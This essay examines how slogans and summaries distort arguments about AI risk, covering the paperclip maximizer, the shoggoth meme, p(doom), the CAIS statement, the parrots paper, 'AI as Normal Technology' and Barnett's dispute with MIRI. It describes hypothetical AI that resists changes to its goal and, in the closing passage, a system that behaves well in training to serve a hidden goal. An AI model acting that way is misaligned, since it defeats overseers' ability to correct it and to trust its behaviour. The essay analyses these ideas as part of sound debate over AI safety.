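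That policy suits an idea few people have heard of. It is less useful for AI risk, which newspapers will cover whether or not researchers talk to them. Vaughan later acknowledged that some misunderstandings do much less harm than others.

Neither writer measured anything. They also disagree less than it seems. When a critic thought Arnold was recommending simpler slogans, Arnold replied that "scale up more carefully" was closer to what he had meant.

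Slogans also suit instructions better than arguments. A commenter on Arnold's post offers "Outside, social distance, wear mask" as a five-word takeaway about Covid-19. People can follow that instruction without knowing the reasons for it. An argument consists of reasons, so a slogan that omits them leaves people with only a claim to agree or disagree with.

### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known image in AI alignment is probably a machine that turns the world into paperclips. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses it twice in discussing superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom first uses it to show that an AI's motives need not resemble ours. A superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal and no wish to rebel, or it could care only about making as many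 paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal.

Later in the paper he explained how the second kind might come about. A "well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the superintelligence starts turning first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

The image of a paperclip maximizer conveys that an AI could destroy us without malice, in pursuit of a goal that sounds harmless, but it omits the hopeful part of Bostrom's argument. He reasoned that a superintelligence with a clear top goal would keep it. This would make a paperclip maximizer hard to correct, but it also means that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. He concluded that the first goal people give a superintelligence is extremely important.

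The paper ends by suggesting that the overall risk is lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could protect them from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. Someone who had heard only about the paperclips would probably guess that the paper argued against building superintelligence.

Many people also conclude from the example that somebody asked for paperclips. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun presents it as an example of "poorly specified" AI and asks readers to imagine giving a capable AI the single objective of making as many paperclips as possible. He adds that the AI need not hate humanity. But Bostrom never wrote that anyone wanted paperclips, and the difference affects the remedy. If the problem is a careless order, people can solve it by wording their orders better.

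Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that people take the paperclip maximizer to be an AI in a paperclip factory that does what its owners had in mind, but too much of it. He says he meant that a superintelligence might end up with a goal whose best possible outcome is worthless, even to someone with a very broad idea of what is valuable.

Researchers now distinguish outer misalignment, in which people specify the wrong goal, from inner misalignment, in which the system learns a different goal from the one they specified. LessWrong's wiki says that Yudkowsky intended the paperclip maximizer to illustrate inner misalignment. It has renamed the page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, after tiny molecular shapes that nobody would ask an AI to make.

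The record doesn't show that the popular reading of the paperclip example distorted an earlier one. The earliest known mention of the example is in a message Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list on 11 March 2003, about an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He doesn't explain in that sentence how the intelligence would get that goal. Bostrom presented his paper that summer and may have written it before March. Yudkowsky remembers an earlier and fuller message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, apparently without success.

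The evidence for Yudkowsky's original meaning is mostly his own later account, and Bostrom's published version, which involves a design mistake, is closer to the outer reading. Yudkowsky's definition in *Paperclip maximizer* fits both readings, because it requires only that the agent always choose the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. A writer who uses the example should say which lesson they mean it to teach.

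Renaming the example has not fully changed its lesson. The wiki page is still mostly about paperclips and concludes that a reliably safe AI must be programmed with human values or with the goal of inferring them. A reader could easily take that as advice to specify the goal properly.

As a better remedy, one forum commenter suggests using several examples. Each misleads people in its own way, so the mistakes tend to cancel out. Candidates on the wiki page include an AI that ends cancer by vaporizing all humans and one that turns all available matter into computers to solve a mathematical problem.

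### The shoggoth with a smiling mask

Since late 2022, people have shared drawings of a large language model as a tentacled monster holding up a small smiley-face mask. The monster, a shoggoth from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, stands for a model trained to predict enormous amounts of text. The mask stands for the further training that turns the model into a polite assistant.

The drawing represents the argument that the further training changes how the model talks but doesn't reveal what goes on inside it, so its politeness is weak evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar situations. The drawing shows the two stages of training and conveys that a model can be polite without anyone understanding how it works.

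The second stage of training might change a model only superficially or quite thoroughly, and researchers can investigate which. A drawing of a mask can't easily express that uncertainty, because the artist has to draw the mask at some size, and a small one suggests that the change is superficial before anyone has checked.

Many viewers will also see a creature with its own wishes that is pretending to be nice. Lovecraft's shoggoths were servants that rebelled against their makers, so anyone who knows the story gets an added motive along with the image. But a model that has learned to continue all kinds of text may have no single character behind the mask, friendly or hostile. (Critics of language models have an animal of their own in "stochastic parrots", a phrase that also stands in for a longer argument.)

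### p(doom)

A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI will lead to a catastrophe. People with very different arguments all use the term, but it does convey roughly how worried someone is, and more precisely than "quite worried" would.

People usually quote a p(doom) without a definition of doom, a date or any reasons. Carlsmith's estimate covered only power-seeking AI and only the period up to 2070, AI Impacts' question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and Yudkowsky's reported 99% was for extinction. In a list of p(doom)s, these would look like answers to the same question.

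Two people who agree on how likely each outcome is can still give very different p(doom)s if they define doom differently. Suppose both see a 10% chance of extinction and a further 15% chance that people survive but permanently lose control. If only one of them counts the second outcome as doom, that person's p(doom) is 25% and the other's is 10%.

The term also makes doom sound independent of what people do. In another invented case, Ana and Ben both put the risk at 60% if companies carry on and 5% if governments halt development. Ana puts the chance of a halt at 50%, so her p(doom) is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5%, or about 33%. Ben puts it at 80%, so his is 16%. Their numbers differ only because Ben is more optimistic about governments, but a reader would think he is more optimistic about AI. Yudkowsky and others have advised against using the term.

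### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave their 2025 book a six-word title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Unlike many slogans, the title includes a condition, so it doesn't predict that anyone will build "it". The word "anyone" also conveys that Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same result from well-meaning builders as from reckless ones.

In the book, the claim has two further conditions. Everyone dies if somebody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI. This leaves open that people with much better methods could build one and survive, as Yudkowsky also allowed in his TIME article.

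Someone who knows only the title will probably conclude that nobody could ever build a superintelligence safely. That differs from the book's claim and supports a different policy. The book's version gives people a reason to wait and do more research, which might seem pointless to anyone who accepts the title's version. The description of *Can We Survive AI?* (Harris, 2025), a podcast episode in which Sam Harris interviews both authors, also leaves out the book's conditions. It promises a discussion of why they believe superintelligent AI "would necessarily end humanity".

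The title also leaves "it" undefined, so a hurried reader might think of the next chatbot. The subtitle in Harris's description, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, makes the meaning clear. Adding "now" after "it" would have partly restored the other conditions.

### A sentence that many people could sign

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

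Unlike the four short forms above, the statement doesn't stand in for something longer, because its signatories shared a conclusion but not an argument for it. It leaves open how likely extinction is, when it might happen, what anyone should do about it, and whether the cause would be a system pursuing the wrong goal or a person using AI to make a weapon. The open letter that Yudkowsky thought too weak had asked for a six-month pause, so people who opposed a pause had a reason not to sign. The statement asked only that the risk be made a priority, so people who were building AI could sign it alongside people who wanted them to stop.

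Even "alongside" is open to interpretation. One signatory could mean that AI deserves as much attention as nuclear war, and another only that it belongs on the same list.

Many headlines reported that experts had warned AI could cause human extinction. That fairly describes what signing the statement implies, since few people would ask the world to prioritize a risk they thought was zero. But it replaces a claim about priorities with one about danger, and readers may then assume, for example, that the signatories think extinction is likely or support a ban. A careful reporter would say the signatories agreed that the risk deserves priority, and would look elsewhere for each one's views on its size and the remedy.

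### Testing a slogan by reconstruction

One way to test what a slogan conveys is to ask someone who knows only the slogan to reconstruct the argument, then count the essential premises they recover and the false ones they add.

The tester should list the argument's premises before asking people to explain the slogan, or she will be tempted to count whatever they say. "Why would someone believe this?" is a better question than "Does this mean that AI would resist being changed?", because the second reveals a premise. People who follow the debate are poor subjects because they supply missing premises from memory. It also helps to tell a second group only the topic and ask them to guess the argument. If both groups supply a premise equally often, the slogan may not have conveyed it.

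As an illustration, take Bostrom's argument that people must give a superintelligence the right goal from the start. The slogan is "An AI told to make paperclips could destroy the world", and an invented respondent answers:

> A company tells a very clever robot to make as many paperclips as possible. Nobody says when to stop, and the robot takes orders literally and can't tell what people really meant. So it uses up everything, including what we need to live. We should be more careful about how we phrase instructions.

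| Load-bearing premise | Recovered? |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence could have almost any goal, however pointless it seems to us | No |
| Well-meaning people could give it the wrong goal by mistake | Yes |
| It would be powerful enough to defeat attempts to stop it | No |
| It would resist changes to its goal | No |
| Pursuing the goal would use up what people need | Yes |

The respondent recovers two of the five premises and adds two false ones, that the robot follows orders literally and that it can't tell what people meant. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could help people work out the real intention behind a request. The danger in his example is that a superintelligence whose goal was paperclips would have no reason to act on that intention. The respondent also adds a company, but this is harmless because the argument doesn't depend on who builds the machine.

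The false premises do more damage than the missing ones. A respondent who had recovered only two premises might notice a gap and ask why nobody switches the robot off. This respondent has a complete story with an easy solution, so he may dismiss anyone who still worries as someone who hasn't thought of giving clearer instructions.

A writer can use the result to choose a better slogan. "A superintelligence with the wrong goal wouldn't let us fix it" is a little longer and less memorable than the paperclips, but it states the fourth premise, suggests the third, and doesn't mention an order that a robot could take literally. A writer who wants to keep the paperclips could say "Nobody asked for the paperclips", which might make people wonder where the goal came from. Testing whether either version works better would require new respondents, since people who have already taken the test know too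 much.

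## Summarizing skeptics and AI ethics critics

People who fear an AI catastrophe often complain that critics attack a cruder argument than the one they made, but they do the same to their critics. The cases below involve researchers who study the present harms of AI, two computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, and an economist who thinks nobody can foresee where AI will lead.

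### What the "stochastic parrots" paper claims

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. They wrote about models such as BERT and GPT-3, before ChatGPT existed, and most of the paper is about costs and risks.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that researchers should weigh a model's environmental impact and financial cost before building it, because the people who bear these burdens are often not the ones who benefit. For example, climate change threatens the Maldives, but nobody was building models of similar size for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. The paper cites an estimate that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 57 times an average person's annual emissions. That figure is easy to misuse because it includes an automated search for the best design. The paper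 also cites an estimate that training BERT once, without tuning, used about as much energy as a flight across America.

They also argued that a huge dataset isn't necessarily representative. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Models trained on such text pick up stereotypes and abusive language, and may amplify them. They recommended collecting only as much text as developers can document.

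"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is best known for its claim about meaning. It argues that a language model learns only from the form of language, so a high score on a test of understanding doesn't show that the model understands anything. It calls such a model a stochastic parrot, a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to probabilities, "but without any reference to meaning". It also argues that people still read meaning and intention into fluent text, and may trust it although nobody is accountable for it.

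### "Language models can do nothing new"

The paper's wording gives this reduction some support. Parrots repeat what they hear, and the authors say that a language model stitches words together haphazardly. They write that "no actual language understanding is taking place" and that a model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the world". Anyone who takes the last phrase literally will expect models to fail at many tasks, so it is fair to test the claim against what models do and what researchers find inside them.

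But the authors never say that models can't produce anything new, and much of the paper would make little sense if they believed it. Even a system that only recombines words can write sentences that nobody has written before. The authors acknowledge "striking gains" on benchmarks and reprint a long answer from GPT-3 as an example of coherent, on-topic text. They also warn that extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a message board with posts by imaginary supporters, which would work only if the posts were convincing.

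A critic who points to a model's original work, such as a new proof, therefore refutes the reduction but leaves the claim about meaning open. To challenge that claim, the critic could argue that a system can learn meaning from form alone. The critic could also reply that current chatbots do not fit the paper's definition of a language model, a system trained to predict text, because developers also train them in other ways.

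Journalists have simplified the paper differently. *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023), a repost of a news report, describes it as "criticizing the capabilities of AI", which omits the environment, the training data and the people harmed. The report also says that all four authors are known for being pushed out of Google over the paper, although the paper's first page lists Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major at the University of Washington.

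### The citation in the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter that Yudkowsky thought too weak. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the letter cited the parrots paper. The letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

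The paper is good evidence that large language models can harm society, so citing it for that claim alone would be accurate. It does not support the fear of nonhuman minds, since its authors deny that language models understand language at all. A reader who sees the paper among the letter's references could easily assume that Bender and Gebru share that fear.

The four listed authors replied on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that the harms come from people and companies that deploy automated systems, and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

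Their reply contains distortions of its own. They say that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms of AI, and they list the explosion of synthetic media as one of those harms. Yet they had just praised the letter for recommending watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic. That recommendation does address the problem, though they could reasonably have called it inadequate.

They also wrote that they had proposed such measures in 2021, but in the paper they only asked whether developers could build models that watermark their text.

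### "Existential risk is a distraction"

Summaries often attribute this view to "AI ethics critics" in general. The DAIR statement comes close to it: "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". But this sentence is about promises of utopia as well as fears of extinction, and "fantasized" shows that the authors doubt the danger is real, not merely that it deserves so much attention.

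The critics also argue, though the summary leaves this out, that describing AI systems as minds leads people to trust the output too readily and to hold the machine responsible instead of its builders. Replying that society can work on present and future risks at once answers their complaint about attention but not their concern about who is held responsible.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, put her objection differently when she told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." This statement is about who suffers while others discuss the future, and on its own it is compatible with thinking that the future risk is real.

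Some people on the other side have noticed that their own side doesn't know the argument well. zchuang, a user of a forum for effective altruists, thought it worrying that the "distraction" argument had caught so many of them off guard. A commenter in the discussion restates it as an accusation that people who warn about extinction are "doing hype marketing for AI products" and using up political capital needed to address present harms. The DAIR statement complains of hype and of a debate steered towards hypothetical risks, but it doesn't accuse the letter's signatories of trying to sell anything, so the word "marketing" adds a motive.

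Another commenter asked what policies the people who make this argument want. The DAIR statement had answered that question by calling for companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when media is synthetic, and be accountable for what their products generate.

The DAIR statement argues that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. This is an empirical claim, but the statement offers no measurements to support it. An experiment could test whether reading such warnings makes people less concerned about discrimination or working conditions. It wouldn't show how legislators divide their time, or whether describing AI systems as if they had minds shifts blame away from companies, so a negative result would refute only part of the argument.

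### Treating everyone who worries as a longtermist

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The DAIR statement calls it "a dangerous ideology" that focuses on hypothetical risks from AI and ignores actual harms. The statement also describes the Future of Life Institute as generally aligned with a vision in which people become posthuman, colonize space and create trillions of digital people.

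People can fear an AI catastrophe without holding all of these views, though a reader could easily conclude otherwise. Someone who cares only about people alive today has an obvious reason to fear extinction, and refuting longtermism would not remove that reason. A longtermist can also oppose space colonization or campaign against exploitative work.

The authors do distinguish the institute from the signatories, saying they aren't surprised that a longtermist organization published such a letter but are dismayed that so many computing professionals signed it. An organization's outlook and funding can also help explain which dangers it emphasizes. Mitchell argued that the letter's priorities benefit the institute's supporters, and Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor. The institute's outlook and funding are relevant to why it published the letter, but they are weak evidence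 about whether the dangers are real.

### What "normal" means in "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, wrote, "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They were contrasting their view with treating AI as something like a separate species. They said the title phrase combines a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Someone can accept the description and reject the other two.

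A person who knows only the essay's title may think it treats AI as unimportant. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, predicted that the title phrase would cause "constructive misinterpretation". A year after the essay appeared, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still thought it necessary to explain that the essay "did not claim that artificial intelligence was boring or unimportant". These remarks show that the title is easy to misread this way, but not how many people have done so.

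Some readers understood the definition and still disliked the word "normal". In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum writer worries about having misunderstood the view, but argues that the word is wrong if AI will eventually be able to replace people in much of what they do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes the definition, marks the parts it disputes, and argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor could disagree with that criticism, but it addresses their actual position.

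In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answered misreadings of their essay "AI as Normal Technology" with a guide in their newsletter of the same name. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title, but it wouldn't have conveyed the contrast with superintelligence. They restated their thesis as a claim about cause and effect: AI affects society when people deploy it, and many steps separate a new capability from its widespread use, so people have many chances to shape the result.

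The thesis therefore doesn't depend on AI capabilities stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, because they expect gradual effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. For the same reason, a critic can't refute them with a high benchmark score alone.

The guide also separates two arguments that a short summary could merge, though a reader can accept either without the other. One is that better capabilities won't overcome the barriers to adoption. The other is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't seem especially hard.

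Narayanan and Kapoor say in an endnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Anyone summarizing their view for readers worried about the automation of AI research should include this caveat.

### An exchange that went wrong and one that went better

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, responded to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The response correctly identifies recursive self-improvement as a major disagreement, but it caricatures their calculations in quotation marks, calling them "well it can't possibly do this" calculations.

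One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's limits was that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. Alexander replied that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. They objected that they had used "human ability" to mean what people can do with training and tools, including AI, and had explicitly rejected a biological definition.

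In their guide, they then asked whether Alexander thought they were suggesting that a time-travelling savanna-dweller could predict elections. He had said nothing of the kind. They also conceded that they should have said more about recursive self-improvement, so their omission caused some of the confusion.

The two sides did better when they wrote together. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, grew out of a workshop where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, who had convened the group, drafted it from conversations with the others. They then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

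The two sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if people developed and deployed it in the next decade, and that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. After most points of agreement, the article explains where the two sides still differ. For example, both expected most existing benchmarks to saturate soon, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought high scores would be a much weaker indication of whether AI could do people's jobs.

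Careless readers can still distort a text that both sides have agreed on. For example, the summary "*AI 2027* now accepts that AI is a normal technology" omits the condition about strong AGI. The summary "Both sides agree that strong AGI won't arrive before 2029" omits "probably" and hides that the *AI 2027* team only barely agreed. The team's median dates for strong AGI at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

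### Scott Alexander and the "safe uncertainty fallacy"

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote an essay about AI on his blog, Marginal Revolution. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander presented the essay as an example of the fallacy that because a situation is completely uncertain, "it'll be fine." He quoted Cowen at length, so readers can compare his summary with Cowen's own words.

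| Alexander's restatement | Cowen's words | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "We can't predict anything about it." | "we can do the short term, albeit imperfectly" | The scope is wider |
| "We have literally no idea how it could go." | AI is "very likely to overturn most of our apple carts" | The uncertainty is greater |
| "Therefore, it'll be fine." | "We should take the plunge. We already have taken the plunge." | Advice becomes a prediction |

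The last change matters most. Someone can advise going ahead with AI without expecting a good outcome, for instance because they think nobody can stop it. Cowen predicted upheaval "No matter how positive or negative the overall calculus of cost and benefit", so he was not promising that things would be fine.

Alexander still had grounds for his criticism. Cowen called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and said this should not impress readers very much. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a risk small. Alexander argued that if an enormous alien starship approached Earth, people could list a hundred possible outcomes, but that wouldn't make the chance of extinction 1%. He also reasonably asked what probability Cowen meant by "distant". His own estimate of extinction from AI was 33%.

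Alexander admitted he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case. He tried three: that inventions have rarely threatened humanity, that extinction is only one of many possibilities, and that people should assume a zero chance of anything nobody can prove. All three concern how likely extinction is.

Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that the post was "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote". He said Alexander had ignored his points that AI development was happening anyway, that China mattered, and that people can't make AI safer until they see more progress. He also mentioned Knightian uncertainty, which can't be expressed as probabilities. Leaving that out is a serious omission, because a critic who rejects the use of probabilities here won't recognize his view in any of the three reconstructions.

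Alexander had quoted some of the points that Cowen found missing from his summary. "We already have taken the plunge" is a short version of Cowen's point that AI is happening anyway, and Alexander answered it with a joke about how good America is at strangling innovation. Alexander also quoted, but did not address, Cowen's argument that the longer people reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become.

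The historical argument is harder to see from Alexander's post. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the Free Press reprint, Cowen begins by arguing that most living Americans have known only safety, without radical technological change, which would make upheaval a return to normal history.

A fairer restatement, drawing on Cowen's reply, would be: "Nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI. Development will continue anyway, competition with China matters, and people can learn to make AI safer only as it advances, so we should go ahead." This argument still has weaknesses, since governments might slow AI down or spend more on safety even if nobody can stop it. But a critic who raises these points is responding to an argument Cowen would recognize.

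Alexander's label spread anyway. In the discussion of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the*, a reader was glad to "have a handle for it now". Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023) summarized Cowen as telling people not to worry about AI, which is close to "it'll be fine". To his credit, Alexander linked to Cowen's reply and his own response in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, and invited readers to revisit the original because he and Cowen disagreed about whether he had misunderstood it.

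### Rules for summarizing the other camp

1. Name a person and a text. "AI ethics critics" have no shared position to quote, and even co-authors may object for different reasons.
2. Look for the author's definition of any ordinary word that carries the argument, such as "normal". If you dislike the definition, report it before you object.
3. Separate what the author predicts from what the author wants people to do. LeCun's objection to instrumental convergence, for example, was mostly about what sensible designers would build.
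4. Check whether your summary would make other parts of the source pointless. If language models could only repeat old text, Bender and colleagues would have had little reason to worry about convincing new propaganda.
5. Restate the argument before you give it a name. A reader who meets the word "fallacy" first will look for a mistake in whatever follows.
6. Read the author's reply, and compare it with the original as well. Authors know what they meant, but they can misremember what they wrote.

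zchuang considered writing an Ideological Turing Test for the AI ethics side. An entry based on the DAIR statement might read:

> Companies already use automated systems in ways that exploit workers, take artists' work and fill the world with synthetic media. Talk of powerful digital minds makes these systems sound more capable than they are, and shifts the blame from the companies to the machines. Governments should make companies disclose how they build these systems and hold them accountable for the output.

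The entry doesn't need the word "distraction". A reader who fears extinction will probably reject part of the second sentence but may have no objection to the third.

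## Judging whether a critique meets the argument it attacks

A critic can restate an argument accurately and still attack a part that the conclusion doesn't need. A critic can also refute something many people believe but the named author never wrote. Anyone judging a critique can find out what has happened by asking these questions in order:

1. Which text is the critic attacking? A good answer names a title, a version and a passage.
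2. Does anyone hold the version under attack? If the named author doesn't, somebody else may.
3. Is the premise under attack load-bearing? Remove it and see whether the conclusion still follows.
4. Does the objection survive when the source's wording goes back in? Replace the critic's paraphrase with the author's own sentence, conditions included, and read the objection again.

Suppose a critic shows that some AI systems never mislead their raters. If she writes "Many people think every AI system deceives its users, and they are wrong", she is correcting a popular belief, which is fair if she can point to people who hold it. That belief deserves an answer even if no researcher would defend it, because voters and ministers may act on it. But if she presents the same evidence as refuting the invented researcher, who wrote only that some systems could mislead raters, she is attacking a strawman.

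An author who replies "I never said that" may have been misrepresented, or may be retreating under pressure to a safer claim, which critics call a motte-and-bailey. Dates help to distinguish the two, because a misrepresented author can usually point to the safer claim in something written before the criticism. A retreating author has also asserted the stronger claim, and may return to it once the criticism stops.

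### A survey about timing and a book about danger

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He complained that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* took its main data on when human-level AI would arrive from surveys of researchers, and he offered his own survey.

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the survey went to 193 fellows of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, and 80 answered. It included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

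| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had missed the argument of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had written that his argument didn't depend on a big AI breakthrough being close, or on anyone being able to predict its date precisely. He argued that a superintelligent AI could have terrible consequences and that people should start work on the problem well in advance.

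Etzioni inferred whether experts saw a threat from when they expected superintelligence to arrive. He assumed that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that people who chose a later date did not see a threat. But Stuart Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" and was very worried. Bostrom also thought that expert surveys gave too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore climate change.

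The claim that superintelligence would be dangerous therefore doesn't depend on when it arrives. Timing matters more for the claim that people should start work now, since there would be little hurry if the danger were a thousand years off. But the survey provides little evidence on that either, because "more than 25 years" covers both 26 years and a thousand. Only the 20 people who answered "never" disagreed with something Bostrom needed, which is that someone will eventually build a superintelligence.

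Dafoe and Russell said little about those 20. They remarked that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". That wording is too strong, because someone can expect something to happen without thinking it inevitable. They also reported that when Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Unlike Etzioni's question, this one covered harm, but the total combines existential catastrophe with milder bad outcomes, so it doesn't show how many respondents feared a catastrophe.

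Etzioni's critique might have been fair if he had aimed it at the press. He began by complaining about news coverage, and in a response printed below Dafoe and Russell's reply, he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. A reader who thought superintelligence was imminent could have learned something from Etzioni's survey, but he named Bostrom, who hadn't said that.

In the same response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said his key point was that statements about AI risk should be judged by data. That is much easier to defend than the claim in his article's subtitle that few of "the people who should really know" believe AI is a threat to humanity. He seems to have retreated from that claim, though editors often write subtitles, and he may never have wanted to defend this one.

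The article's title also varies by source. Dafoe and Russell cite it as "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", while AI Impacts lists it as "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". Critics of Etzioni should say which title they mean, but the survey didn't ask about threats, so it supports neither.

### Understanding, specifying and caring

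The dispute over MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, is harder to judge because both sides quote the same old texts. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished three things an AI project might achieve:

- The system understands what people value.
- People have specified those values, meaning that they have an explicit function that says how good any outcome is.
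- The system cares about those values and acts on them.

Barnett thought AI was well on its way to a specification of human values about as good as an ordinary person's judgement, which MIRI had said would be hard to achieve. His reason was that people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and read a sensible answer. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

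The oldest of the texts, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), describes an imaginary device that brings about any outcome you specify. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so you tell it to maximize her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck.

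Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" made a similar point about AI. Nate Soares wrote a paper on how machines could learn values, and in a 2017 talk he used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. MIRI also published a technical agenda. Each text contains something for both sides:

| Text | For Barnett: specifying values is hard | For MIRI: making a system care is hard |
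|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality" | A safe genie "must share the same values that led you to make the wish" |
| Bensinger, 2013 | The programmer's "imperfect understanding" of human values determines what the AI does | It does so "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values" |
| Soares, 2016 paper | "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task" | A machine that understands its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended" |
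| MIRI's agenda, 2017 | Writing out people's full intentions is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" | "the system must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them" |
| Soares, 2017 talk | Mickey's objective "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about" | The system must be "correctly hooked up" to its objective |

Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of, and that anyone who had found that view in his old texts by "clever textual close reading" had made a mistake. Barnett replied that he had not found that view and had said so in the post. Yudkowsky was answering a version of the charge that Barnett had explicitly rejected.

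Other people have read the argument as claiming that an AI would not understand what humans want. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to an earlier critic, Richard Loosemore, had to explain that the AI in Yudkowsky's argument would know perfectly well that nobody wanted to be put on a dopamine drip, but "just won't care." In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to say that people were misrepresenting it in this way. He wrote that the essay was about how much information it takes to describe human values, and that this matters for what an AI has to want, not for what it can understand.

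MIRI's claim about caring was in print at least ten years before Barnett's post, so nobody made it up to explain away GPT-4. But MIRI had also named specification as a difficulty, so Barnett is right to reject the claim that MIRI only ever worried about caring. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI is "always in every instance" talking about getting something into an AI's preferences. This is hard to reconcile with Soares's talk, which described both learning what people value and connecting the system to it as critical work.

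Even if specification is now easy, MIRI's conclusion still follows if making a system care is hard enough. Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" at false beliefs but not at wrong preferences. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, while one that values the wrong things can still do chemistry well. A commenter objected that developers choose what training penalizes, so they can punish bad behaviour as reliably as bad chemistry. Bensinger replied that a system with an unrelated goal might behave well in training because it believed this would serve that goal, and training would reward it just the same.

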